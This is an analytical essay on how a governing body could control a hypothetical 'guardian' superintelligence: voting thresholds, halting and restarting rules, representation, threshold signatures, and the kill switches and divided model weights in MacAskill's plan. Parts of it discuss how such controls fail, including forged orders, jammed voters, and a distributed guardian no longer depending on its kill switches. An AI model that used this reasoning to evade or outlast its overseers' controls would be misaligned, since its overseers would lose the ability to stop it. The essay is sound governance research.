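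The Council is supposed to stop a request for an inspection only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. After an inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours, so 22 members could prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Negotiators settled on 30 as a compromise with China, which had wanted two-thirds. An evenly split council would therefore block a nuclear inspection, although the same split would let a chemical inspection go ahead.

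The test-ban treaty reverses its default once an inspection is under way. The inspectors send in a progress report after 25 days and carry on unless 26 members, a majority of the full membership, vote to stop them. They need 26 votes in favour to drill. A guardian's founders could copy this fairly closely by making votes to begin an operation or interrupt it halfway hard to win, and by requiring separate approval for anything destructive.

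Neither treaty provides much evidence of how its default works in practice. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The chemical weapons convention has been in force since 1997, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that the organisation still prepares for challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one. Making action the default doesn't help if nobody is willing to start the process, and governments may hold back because they fear that the inspectors will find nothing or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

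An unnecessary inspection also does little harm. It leaves the factory intact, and reviewers can later work out what went wrong. The same default is much harder to defend for an operation that destroys the factory.

### The trade court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has probably the best-known reversed default. Before its founding in 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed, including the one that had lost. Under the WTO's rule of *reverse consensus*, a ruling takes effect unless every member objects. The winner has no reason to object, so rulings take effect practically automatically.

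The losing side in a World Trade Organization dispute could appeal to the Appellate Body, a court with seven seats. Filling those seats took consensus, so a single member could block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every one, complaining that the judges had gone beyond their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 two judges' terms ended, leaving only one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal.

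A panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, and the appeals court has no judges, so appeals stay pending indefinitely. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing, which restores the veto that the founders removed in 1995. Some members have agreed to send appeals against each other to arbitrators, but the United States isn't one of them.

This happened without any change to the rule on rulings. The founders had reversed the default for the decision that mattered most but kept the old default for appointing judges. A guardian's court would have the same weakness if a single state could block appointments. Requiring a two-thirds vote to appoint judges would remove that risk, but it could also let a large bloc fill the court with sympathetic judges, so terms would have to be staggered.

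### The same five members with the default reversed

The earlier council has five members who are each right 80% of the time. If the guardian is already acting and continues unless all five vote to stop it, it will continue against 99.97% of real threats, because all five will wrongly vote to stop it only 0.03% of the time. It will also continue against 67% of false threats, because all five will correctly vote to stop it 33% of the time.

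These are the figures for a council in which any one vote is enough to act, since one supporter can now keep an operation going. When everybody votes, letting *k* of *n* members stop the guardian has the same result as requiring *n* − *k* + 1 votes for action. Founders can therefore get the same result from either default by adjusting the number of votes required.

The defaults differ when some members don't answer. In the table, three of five votes decide the matter, and an attacker may have cut off two members.

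| Rule | Real threats, all five answer | Real threats, two silent | False threats, all five answer | False threats, two silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only if three vote for it | 94% | 51% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Acts unless three vote against it | 94% | 99% | 6% | 49% |

If silence counts as refusal, an attacker who jams two capitals nearly halves the chance of a response. If silence counts as consent, someone who wants the guardian to strike an innocent rival can fake a threat and jam the same two capitals, and the strike will go ahead about half the time. The default should therefore depend on whether wrongly acting or failing to act would do more damage. Silence could count as consent to cutting a laboratory's power, but it should count as refusal when the action would kill people, unless missing a real threat would be far worse.

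### Standing permission with later review

A guardian could have *standing permission* to act against certain listed dangers without asking first, and the governing body would review each case later. A slower process would not stop an attack that takes minutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention works a little like this, since its Council can hardly organise a vote before the inspectors set out.

A review can't undo a wrongful death or restore a government that fell while the guardian was disarming its army. Reviewers might also have little to go on except the guardian's own records, in which case they would mostly be checking whether its account was consistent. Members who liked the result of an operation could also block the appointment of reviewers, as Russia and China did with the Iran panel.

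Standing permission therefore fits acts that a later vote can reverse, such as isolating a computer network or holding a shipment at a port, but the governing body has to be able to reverse them in practice. If any great power could veto an order to release the shipment, the guardian might hold it for as long as the trade ban on Iraq lasted, which was 13 years. The permission would be safer if the guardian had to release what it had seized after a set time unless the body voted to extend the hold.

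### Emergency action that lapses

A body could also let a few officials order an operation that ends automatically unless the full membership approves it. They can act quickly because their order is temporary. MIRI's draft treaty does something similar with its 30-day changes to limits, though three days might suit a guardian better.

In national politics, though, states of emergency often continue after the reasons for them have gone. An American state of emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so a president who wants to keep the powers can do so. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it had to use a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's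 emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the emergency continued.

South Africa's constitution has a better design. An emergency there ends after 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and every later extension needs 60%. Each extension can last at most three months. In a council of nine, the first renewal might require five votes, the second six and the third seven, so an operation that was losing support would eventually stop.

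Rising thresholds work badly against a lasting danger. If the guardian is containing an engineered virus, three members could end the quarantine by withholding their votes at the third renewal, and they might do so to win concessions on another issue. An attacker who knows the timetable can also wait until the order lapses. Officials, meanwhile, could get around the limit by declaring a new emergency on the day the old one ends. The rules would have to forbid a second declaration based on the same facts, and somebody would have to judge whether the facts were new.

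A lapse can end some emergency measures before others. The guardian might have to stop destructive operations after three days but keep up a quarantine until the members had voted on it. A time limit can't prevent damage done in the first hour, so the emergency officials should not have the power to order irreversible acts, except perhaps against a danger that would become irreversible within hours.

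### A halt by few and a restart by many

Halting the guardian should take fewer votes than starting it, because there may not be time for a long debate if the guardian is faulty. But if one member can halt it alone, as the kill switches in MacAskill's plan apparently allow, a state planning an invasion could shut it down before attacking.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose nine members decide independently. In a crisis, each has a 5% chance of wanting an unjustified halt, by mistake or as cover for an attack. If the guardian is faulty, each has a 60% chance of noticing.

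| Members needed for a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance of halting a faulty guardian |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.97% |
| Two | 7% | 99.6% |
| Three | 0.8% | 97.5% |
| Four | 0.06% | 90% |

Requiring three members instead of one to call a halt removes nearly all the unjustified halts and reduces safety only slightly. Whether to require four depends on how dangerous a faulty guardian would be. This reasoning relies on the weak assumption that members act independently. Three allies planning a war together would all call for a halt at once, and a government acting alone could try to bribe or threaten two others into joining it. Requiring the three to come from different alliances would help, as long as the alliances didn't change.

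A restart should take more votes than a halt, since the members need to be confident that somebody has found and repaired the fault. But if it takes six of nine, any four members, including states that never wanted the guardian, can veto every restart and keep it off permanently. If the guardian restarted automatically after two days, nobody could use a halt to abolish it, but a dangerous machine might come back on while the members were still arguing about the repair.

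A compromise would let three members stop the guardian for two days and five members extend the stop, after which restarting it would take six votes. If the three could not persuade two others, the guardian would come back on after two days, even if they were right about a fault. To keep three mistaken members from halting it repeatedly, each member might be allowed to call for only one halt a year unless it had new evidence.

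Two days is still enough time for an invasion. The founders could reduce the danger by keeping some functions on during a halt, such as watching for troop movements and intercepting missiles. These would need to run on separate systems so that a fault in the main guardian couldn't affect them too. However, the members couldn't quickly shut off any function that stays on during a halt. A random delay of up to a day between the call and the halt would make it harder to time an attack, but a faulty guardian could do a lot of harm in a day.

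The danger also depends on what weapons states still have. If the guardian has already dismantled most of them, few countries could conquer anyone in two days, though a small group could attack with an engineered virus in much less time. The halt is riskiest in the guardian's early years, when armies are still intact. Members are also most likely to need the switch in those years, while the guardian is new.

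## Votes for persons rather than states

Under all these rules, governments vote on whether to start the guardian, halt it or change its mandate. But the guardian would have power over every person on Earth, and many governments don't answer to the people they rule.

The case for giving votes to persons starts from the idea that people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) recounts the political theorist David Held's argument from the 1990s that when such decisions move from the national to the global level, democratic control has to follow. A guardian would be an extreme case because nobody could move out of its reach, whereas people can sometimes flee a bad government.

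A government's vote can also misrepresent its citizens. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* estimates that about 77 UN members, with some 48% of the world's people, may not hold sound elections. The estimate is old, but China alone still has 17% of the world's people. Even where elections are sound, a UN delegate represents at best those who voted for the government, and opposition parties are not represented. Many people in democracies also feel ignored. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of 24 countries, a median of 74% thought elected officials didn't care what people like them think.

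A dictator's vote may still protect the dictator's subjects. If the guardian mistakenly attacked their country, they would suffer along with their rulers, and their government's vote might be the only thing that could have prevented the attack. So the case for giving persons votes is a better argument for adding those votes than for abolishing states' votes.

### Clark and Sohn's assembly

A Cold War plan comes closest to putting a people's assembly in charge of a force that no state could resist. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter under which every country would disarm completely, leaving a UN peace force as the world's only army. To make this acceptable, they turned the General Assembly into a body that represented peoples, according to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*.

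Clark and Sohn proposed giving larger countries more seats in the Assembly, up to a limit of 30, and the smallest countries one. The United States would therefore have had as many seats as India or China. With today's populations, that would be one seat for every 12 million Americans and one for every 49 million Indians. They didn't insist on these numbers. *World Parliamentary Assembly* recounts that they wanted a "radical, yet equitable, change" in representation before the Assembly received limited powers to make law.

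National legislatures would choose the first representatives, and voters would take over in stages. This might have worked in countries with free elections. In a dictatorship, the ruling party would have picked the first representatives and probably controlled the later elections.

Under the plan, the peace force could have acted fairly quickly, because a small executive council drawn from the Assembly would have directed it without vetoes. But the plan needed a new treaty or an amended Charter. It also required the great powers to give up their armies as well as their vetoes, and none of them came close to agreeing.

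### A parliament at the UN

The campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, launched in 2007, proposes a much more modest first step, an advisory assembly. The General Assembly can create advisory bodies by its own vote, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. National parliaments would send some of their members at first, and direct elections could come later. The European Parliament began this way in 1952, and voters first elected it in 1979.

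An advisory parliament could criticise a guardian's orders but not stop them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) proposes a parliament that would vote on laws. Each country would get at least two of up to 800 seats, with the rest distributed by population. Indigenous peoples, young people and local authorities would each get three delegates who could speak but not vote. Most laws would need three-quarters or four-fifths of the votes in both this parliament and the General Assembly, where every state would normally have one vote.

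The two seats guaranteed to each of the 193 members take up 386 of the 800. The 81 least populous countries, which have about 2% of the world's people, would hold 162 seats, enough to block a four-fifths vote in the chamber that is supposed to represent persons.

China would have about 72 seats, and its parliament, whose members face no competitive elections, would presumably fill them with supporters of the government. The assembly could refuse to seat delegates who were not freely elected, but then China's 1.4 billion people would have no representatives. Secret voting might let some delegates defy their governments, but it would have the same drawback as secret ballots among states.

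A parliament of 800 could vote online within hours if its members were on call. Getting three-quarters of two chambers to agree would usually take much longer, which suits a change to the mandate but not an attack. A worldwide referendum would be slower still. India's 2024 election, in which 642 million people voted, took six weeks.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Organisers can select ordinary people at random, as courts do with juries, instead of holding elections. In 2021 a group of organisations used this method to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change online. The participants presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference but had no power over governments.

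A larger lottery would match the world's population closely. In the table, the other allocations are for comparison, and all use populations in 2026.

| Way of allotting seats | India | China | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn's plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Two per country, the rest of 800 by population | 76 | 72 | 19 | 2 |
| All 800 by population | 143 | 136 | 34 | 0 |
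| Lottery for 1,000 seats, on average | 178 | 170 | 42 | 0.001 |

Someone from Tuvalu would win a seat less than once in 800 draws. But a lottery gives each Tuvaluan the same chance of a seat as each Indian, which no allocation of whole seats to countries can do.

A randomly drawn assembly has to be fairly large. If 52% of humanity opposed a proposal, an assembly of 100 would have about a 31% chance of approving it, and an assembly of 1,000 about a 10% chance. If 60% opposed it, an assembly of 1,000 would almost never approve it. These figures assume that everyone drawn takes part, but busy, frightened or uninterested people would often refuse.

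Lotteries need no election, so they could include people who have never had a free vote. The organisers would still have to reach them, and North Korea could keep the organisers out. A government that let its citizens take part could threaten their families. Letting members move abroad with their relatives while they serve would help those who are allowed to leave.

Anyone can organise an advisory assembly, as the 2021 organisers did, but only the guardian's founders could give it authority. A panel of 1,000 could serve in shifts and vote within an hour of a request. Short terms would make vote-buying harder than it is with states, because a briber would not know whom to approach until the draw.

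Randomly chosen members would probably be poor at deciding whether a secret laboratory was making a virus. If each of 1,001 people had a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each had a 45% chance, the majority would be wrong just as often. The members' judgements would not be independent if they knew only what the guardian or a few experts told them. A randomly chosen panel is better suited to questions of value, such as whether the guardian should ever be allowed to kill.

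### What humanity would want

Elections and lotteries record what people want now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should instead act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be.

If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is for A while his *volition*, or underlying wish, is for B. The AI would model each person, work out what that person would want after learning and thinking much more, and act where the results agree. Goertzel's Nanny similarly estimates what a majority would oppose, but without imagining this further learning and thought.

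Yudkowsky would count everyone alive and give the programmers no extra votes. The strength and clarity of preferences would matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

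Yudkowsky argues for including everyone, even the programmers' enemies, by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers are about to build the first superintelligence. An outsider could not persuade them to abandon their religion, but might persuade them that they could be wrong and should take all of humanity into account. The programmers would want an American team to do the same. If all sides accept this advice, they have less reason to fight over who builds the AI first. This is attractive for a guardian, since other rules give states so much to fight over.

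The programmers could set up this system without a treaty. People in dictatorships would count without having to register, travel or reveal their opinions. Decisions could be as fast as the AI's calculations. But with no ballots to recount, the governing body couldn't tell whether the guardian had calculated correctly, since a faulty guardian would also report that humanity agreed with it.

Yudkowsky thought the project might need a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the AI before its final launch but could not steer it towards a future they preferred. If a guardian AI had a Last Judge, one person would hold the final check on a system meant to take everyone into account.

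*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. Enough learning could turn the hunter-gatherer into something like the computer scientist, with wishes the original hunter-gatherer would not recognise. Yudkowsky's proposal gives less weight to wishes that are far from what people now understand, but nobody knows how to measure that distance.

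Yudkowsky also admits that 80% of people might want to strip the other 20% of their say. His proposal contains no bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. That worry is reasonable for an AI that would shape the whole future, but a guardian has a narrower job, and a minority would probably be safer with imperfect written limits than with none.

The essay describes what an AI should aim at but not how to build it. Even if engineers solved that problem, the method would be more useful to a guardian's governing body as a forecast than as a vote. If the guardian predicted that people would come to regret an order, the body could ask them about it.

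### What people say they want

In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022), Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Using a method from market research, they asked each person to choose between imaginary versions of the UN with different combinations of features. The features, listed in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, included how countries choose delegates, how many votes each country has, whether some members have vetoes and how the UN enforces its decisions. Comparing many choices shows how much each feature matters to people.

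Ghassim and colleagues found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority, and for giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. According to LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*, the most popular option was often not the one the UN uses. People's answers depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

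Between 2017 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries that together have 54% of the world's population. Each person read one randomly chosen description of a world government and said whether they supported it. Some descriptions called it democratic, and others gave it "the right and the power" to deal with issues such as peace, poverty and climate change, while national governments kept control of everything else.

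| Description of the world government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, with the COVID-19 wording | 72% | 74% |

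Calling the government democratic raised support by 19 percentage points when every country counted equally. Limiting its job raised support by almost as much, which is encouraging for a guardian with a narrow mandate. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority.

The population-weighted column is less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. China and India have about two-thirds of the people in the 17 countries, so most of the weight falls on fewer than 2,300 respondents, who were divided among several descriptions. The COVID-19 versions ran only in 2021, in ten countries that did not include China or India, so those rows are not comparable with the others. All respondents were internet users.

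Support was generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, weaker or less free. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in populous countries may expect more influence under a democratic world government. If so, some of the support comes from national self-interest.

The survey respondents were not asked to approve a machine that could disarm their own country, and their support might fall a lot if they heard about that. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* also raises the question of how far support for more democratic international organisations reflects real dissatisfaction. People may like the idea of a world parliament without feeling that they badly need one. The surveys are good evidence that humanity would not reject every global authority, but weak evidence that it would accept a guardian.

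### Would the United States refuse?

In their note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. Their first reason is that the United States would have to give up too much power in a global democracy, so a strong push for one might lead it to build AGI alone and end in something like autocracy. MacAskill's defence of an American majority is similar.

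This argument is convincing about who would give the guardian its daily orders. Americans would have only about 4% of the votes, and their answers to Ghassim and Pauli don't suggest that voters would force the government to share control. But an assembly of persons could have a smaller role, with its consent needed only to widen the guardian's mandate. The United States and its partners could then no longer widen the mandate on their own, but nobody could use the assembly to give the guardian new powers over Americans without the partners' agreement. A government that wanted a limited guardian might accept that.

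Their second reason is that the gain from including everyone may be small. Going from one ruler to representing 100 million people increases the number included by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it by only about one. Including more people matters to them because a wider range of moral views makes it more likely that some decision-makers are thoughtful. They also point out that a global democracy would leave out most beings who matter morally, such as future people and animals.

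Counting representation in factors of ten gives the odd result that replacing one dictator with a committee of 100 (two factors of ten) would be twice as valuable as extending representation from 800 million people to eight billion (one factor of ten). This reasoning is somewhat persuasive if the aim is only to collect different moral ideas, since a good sample of a few thousand people would contain most of them. It is much weaker if the aim is to protect people from the guardian, because the seven billion left out would include most of the guardian's likely targets. Living people also shouldn't be excluded just because future people can't vote.

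### The 64% who favoured strong leaders or soldiers

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the military run their country. The figure was 31% in the eight countries they consider most likely to join an AGI project (the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia).

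The figures come from the same 2023 survey of 30,861 people as the finding about officials who don't care. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, and doesn't give 64% anywhere. By coincidence, 31% is also the number MacAskill and Hadshar give for the likely members.

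The 64% figure is probably an average weighted by population. Weighting the survey's country results this way gives at least 59%, and more if some people liked only one of the two systems. India has about 42% of the surveyed countries' population, and without it an average of 64% would fall to about 50%.

Weighting by population is a fair choice for an argument about one person, one vote, because Indians would have votes in proportion to their numbers. But the survey doesn't cover China or most other authoritarian countries, so it can't provide a figure for the world. It also doesn't show a neat divide between safe founders and risky outsiders. The figures for the United States and Britain were 32% and 37%, according to The Independent, both above the median for all 24 countries.

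The question measures something weaker than a wish to abolish democracy, because people could approve of several systems, and many did. In India, 79% also called representative democracy a good system, so at least 64% must have approved of both. When Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, almost nobody proposed replacing it. Someone who wants a strong leader at home also may not want a foreign leader with a guardian AI.

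The objection still can't be dismissed, because the survey described a leader who acts without interference from parliament or the courts. Voters who like that at home may not defend similar checks on a guardian. Requiring a large majority for any expansion of the mandate would reduce the danger. Restricting the vote to today's democracies would not remove it, because opinion there can change too. Support for a strong leader rose between 2017 and 2023 in two countries on MacAskill and Hadshar's list, from 6% to 16% in Germany and from 23% to 35% in South Korea.

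### Voters who can be copied

If votes depend on population, a state can gain votes by adding people. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that AGI could make this easy, through artificial wombs and robots that raise children, or through digital citizens. They therefore want to fix each country's voting power in advance.

Digital citizens would be the harder case. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could copy themselves as quickly as someone could supply the computers. If each copy were a person with a vote, the United States could outvote the rest of the world after its population had doubled five times. Tuvalu, the smallest member, would need 20 doublings, which would take less than two years if each doubling took a month.

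Copies would also tend to vote alike, at least at first, so a million copies of one person would enlarge the electorate without making it wiser.

Fixed voting power prevents this kind of takeover but becomes unfair as populations change. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this problem, which can arise even without new technology. If founders had fixed votes by population in 1950, Germany would now have almost twice as many votes as Nigeria, even though Nigeria has nearly three times as many people.

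One alternative is to make copies share the original's vote. If a person made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so copying would bring no political advantage. But after 20 years apart, the ten might have different friends, work and opinions, and each could reasonably object to having only a tenth of a vote. Giving them full votes after a waiting period would only delay the takeover, since a patient government could start copying early.

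The governing body could also limit how fast each country's voting population can grow, perhaps to 3% a year. Ordinary births would nearly always fit under the limit, so countries like Nigeria could still gain votes. A state that copied its citizens faster than this would have to divide its permitted votes among more people. Even at 3%, a population doubles in about 23 years, so the limit would need regular review.

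A stricter rule would admit digital voters only after the existing electorate agreed. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly starts by counting the humans alive at the launch and lets them decide whether to include other beings, such as chimpanzees. But people might never agree to share power, even with digital minds that had as strong a claim to a vote as they did. Those minds would then have no say over the guardian, even if it could switch them off.

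## How a vote reaches the machine

The result of a vote has to reach the guardian AI as an order, and the guardian would need a test for whether that order is valid. A voting rule binds the guardian only if the test accepts every valid decision and nothing else. A forged order could start an attack if the test is too loose, and the guardian could ignore a genuine order to stop if the test is too strict. The UN Security Council hardly needs this step because its president announces the count and each government decides for itself what to do, as Russia and China did when they denied that the sanctions on Iran had returned.

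### Keys and thresholds

The obvious tool is a digital signature. Each member has a private key, a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The member signs a text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Changing one word of the text makes the signature invalid. The guardian would store the members' public keys and reject any order without the right signatures.

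With a *threshold signature*, *n* parties hold shares of a single private key. Any *k* of them, but no fewer, can sign jointly, and the key stays divided even as they sign. The American standards institute NIST (2026) is collecting designs for such schemes.

If the secret is 7 and any two of nine members should be able to use it, their shares can be points on a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The first member gets the height after one step (10), the second gets the height after two (13), and so on. Any two members can work out the line and follow it back to 7. One member alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can start at any height. If three members must agree, the shares are points on a curve that takes three points to determine. In a threshold signature, the members never reconstruct the secret. Each uses a share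 to make part of a signature, and the parts combine into a whole one.

Members could also sign separately with their own keys. According to *draft-hallambaker-threshold-sigs*, a working document for an internet standard, separate signatures give the checker more information, but someone has to specify the acceptance rule independently. Separate signatures reveal who agreed, which the guardian needs to know to apply the more complicated voting rules. A single joint signature needn't reveal this. The table shows what the guardian would have to check in a council of nine.

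| Voting rule | What the guardian checks |
|---|---|
| Majority of all members | Any five signatures |
| Vetoes for two great powers | Five signatures, including both of theirs |
| Weighted votes, 51 of 100 needed | Signatures, and a list of each member's votes |
| Majorities of states and of people | Five signatures, and an up-to-date population table |
| Majority of the votes cast | Signed votes for and against, and a deadline |

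Whoever updates the population table can change the result without using or altering a signing key. The last row also poses a problem, because a machine that required 18 signatures would have rejected the IAEA Board's finding against Syria, which passed with 17 votes.

The internet already has a working example of divided control. A master key certifies the top level of the system that turns website names into addresses. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds this key, and the officers must come from separate organisations, none of which runs the system. The counting rule is the same as in a threshold signature, although here the device holds the key. Outside witnesses attend the signing ceremonies to build public trust, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The arrangement is decent evidence that *k* of *n*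 people can routinely control a key. It is much weaker evidence about a guardian, because the officers carry out an agreed procedure and have little reason to refuse, while members of a governing body would disagree about the order itself.

### Aarne and Petrie's rules for AI chips

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how several states could jointly control a set of rules built into AI chips. Each chip would have an extra security processor that enforces the rules. For example, it could block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Applying this proposal for chips to a guardian AI is an inference.

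In the basic version, a chip accepts new rules only if every *approver* has signed them. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and manufacturers would put each approver's public key into the chips during assembly. Requiring every signature makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver most relaxed about risk decide how strict the rules can get, and each extra approver slows agreement. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one approver's key.

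Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed the next set. Without an expiry date, an owner who preferred the old rules could keep them by never updating. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly.

With an expiry date, one approver could refuse to sign anything and let everybody's chips shut down at the deadline unless it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority of approvers extend the old rules. They consider letting any single approver do this, but an approver could then agree to stricter rules in public and quietly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

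Suppose there are five approvers and the rules expire on 31 March. Four sign stricter rules, but the fifth refuses, so the change fails. Three then sign an extension, which keeps the old rules in force until the end of June. One approver can block a change, but it takes three to stop the chips. With only three approvers, two can stop them, and Aarne and Petrie worry that two could use this to make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome that leverage if it forced fairer sharing of benefits or more safety.

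A rule that lets a majority extend an existing mandate would have saved the UN's panel on Iran sanctions from the Russian and Chinese vetoes. It would also suit a guardian's mandate fairly well, since one hostile member couldn't end everyone's protection by waiting for the mandate to expire. But a majority can keep extending the old mandate while a single approver blocks every correction, so the founders' first text might last for decades, including its mistakes.

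Keys also make membership harder to end. A state can leave a treaty organisation by sending a letter, but it keeps its veto if the machine still requires its signature. Removing its key would change the rules, so the departing state would have to sign the change. If an approver lost its key, nobody could change the rules again unless the founders had provided for replacements.

### Why large states would want a block

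Under *k*-of-*n* voting, any *k* of *n* votes are enough to change the rules, and states can have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie think even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to get a vote. The system would still work if a key were lost, and it could respond faster to new risks.

Large states would worry that the others could combine to pass rules that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, perhaps over a political quarrel or to make that country share its technology. A large state would therefore want enough votes to block a change alone. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, but it should be *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 can't block it, because the other 67 are enough to pass it. The state needs 34.

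At most two states can each hold 34 of 100 votes, enough to block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. For each of five great powers to be able to block a decision alone, the threshold would have to be at least 81, and at 81 they would need all 100 votes between them. At 85, the IMF's threshold for important matters, each would need 16 votes, leaving 20 for the rest of the world. The great powers might as well ask for approvers' keys, which is roughly what Aarne and Petrie expect, and that would restart the argument over vetoes.

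They also see a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, since that state may be the one gathering too much power. States might agree to this if they didn't know which of them would be outvoted, but that assumption is doubtful, as it is in Maggi and Morelli's model.

### A minimum ruleset and a ban on tightening

When its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a permanent *minimum ruleset* instead of locking. This would be stricter than the normal rules but would allow small computations whatever the approvers decided. A state that lost a *k*-of-*n* vote could decline the new rules and use the minimum. Aarne and Petrie compare the minimum to a bill of rights, but they doubt that major states would accept it indefinitely, because it would shut them out of frontier research. They also think it would be very hard to build into early chips.

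A guardian would need a list of minimum duties it keeps performing if its mandate lapses, such as intercepting missiles, and a list of actions no majority can order, such as attacking a state to make it change its vote. The lists can conflict, because a rule that the guardian may never enter a hospital's computers gives an attacker a reason to work from a hospital.

Another option is a *ratchet*, which lets rules become looser but never tighter. Chip owners would then have no reason to fear abusive restrictions later. But nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger, so the ratchet makes sense only if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments banning all large computations after a major accident, then adding exceptions as they learn which ones are safe.

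A ratchet for a guardian has to work in the opposite direction from one for chips, because looser rules for a chip give people more freedom, while a looser mandate gives the guardian more power over them. The governing body could take powers away but never add any. This would protect against a growing mandate more firmly than any large-majority requirement would. But the body could never tell a guardian built to stop engineered viruses to deal with a danger that nobody had thought of at launch. Founders who foresaw this problem would be tempted to write a very broad mandate at the start.

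Aarne and Petrie would also like to ban future rules that favour or harm particular states, but they find it hard to state the ban precisely enough for a chip. A superintelligent guardian could probably understand it without more precise wording. But the guardian would then decide which of its governing body's orders were fair enough to obey, so a full set of signatures would no longer guarantee that it obeyed.

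### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's plan for Forethought relies on physical control as well as votes. Every founder would have access to the kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if technically feasible. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders, so six must agree and any four can block it. Both measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half of the data centres, from taking control of them all once AGI exists.

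The two safeguards don't depend on vote shares. The United States could carry an ordinary decision alone with its 52%, but it would need five other founders to decrypt the weights. If the project ever had to move or restart its AI, the number of founders who agreed would matter more than their share of the vote. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix mentions neither safeguard. This seems a serious gap, because a government that later wanted sole control could argue that it had never agreed to them.

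Aarne and Petrie describe a chip that needs a signed licence to run, which any one of several major states can issue. This works in nearly the opposite way to a kill switch.

| Safeguard | Who can start or continue | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Divided weights | Six of nine founders can start | Four can refuse beforehand, nobody afterwards |
| Kill switches | Nobody can overrule a halt, as far as the plan says | Apparently any one founder |
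| Licence from any major state | One state can continue | All the major states together |

The licence protects a country's chips as long as one major state supports that country. It would be a poor choice for a guardian, because a single state could keep a faulty machine running. With divided weights, if six founders decrypt the model and start it, and four later regret it, those four can't stop the running copy by taking their parts back. Kill switches can stop a running system, but only if it still depends on the data centres that have them, and a guardian with machines all over the world might not depend on them.

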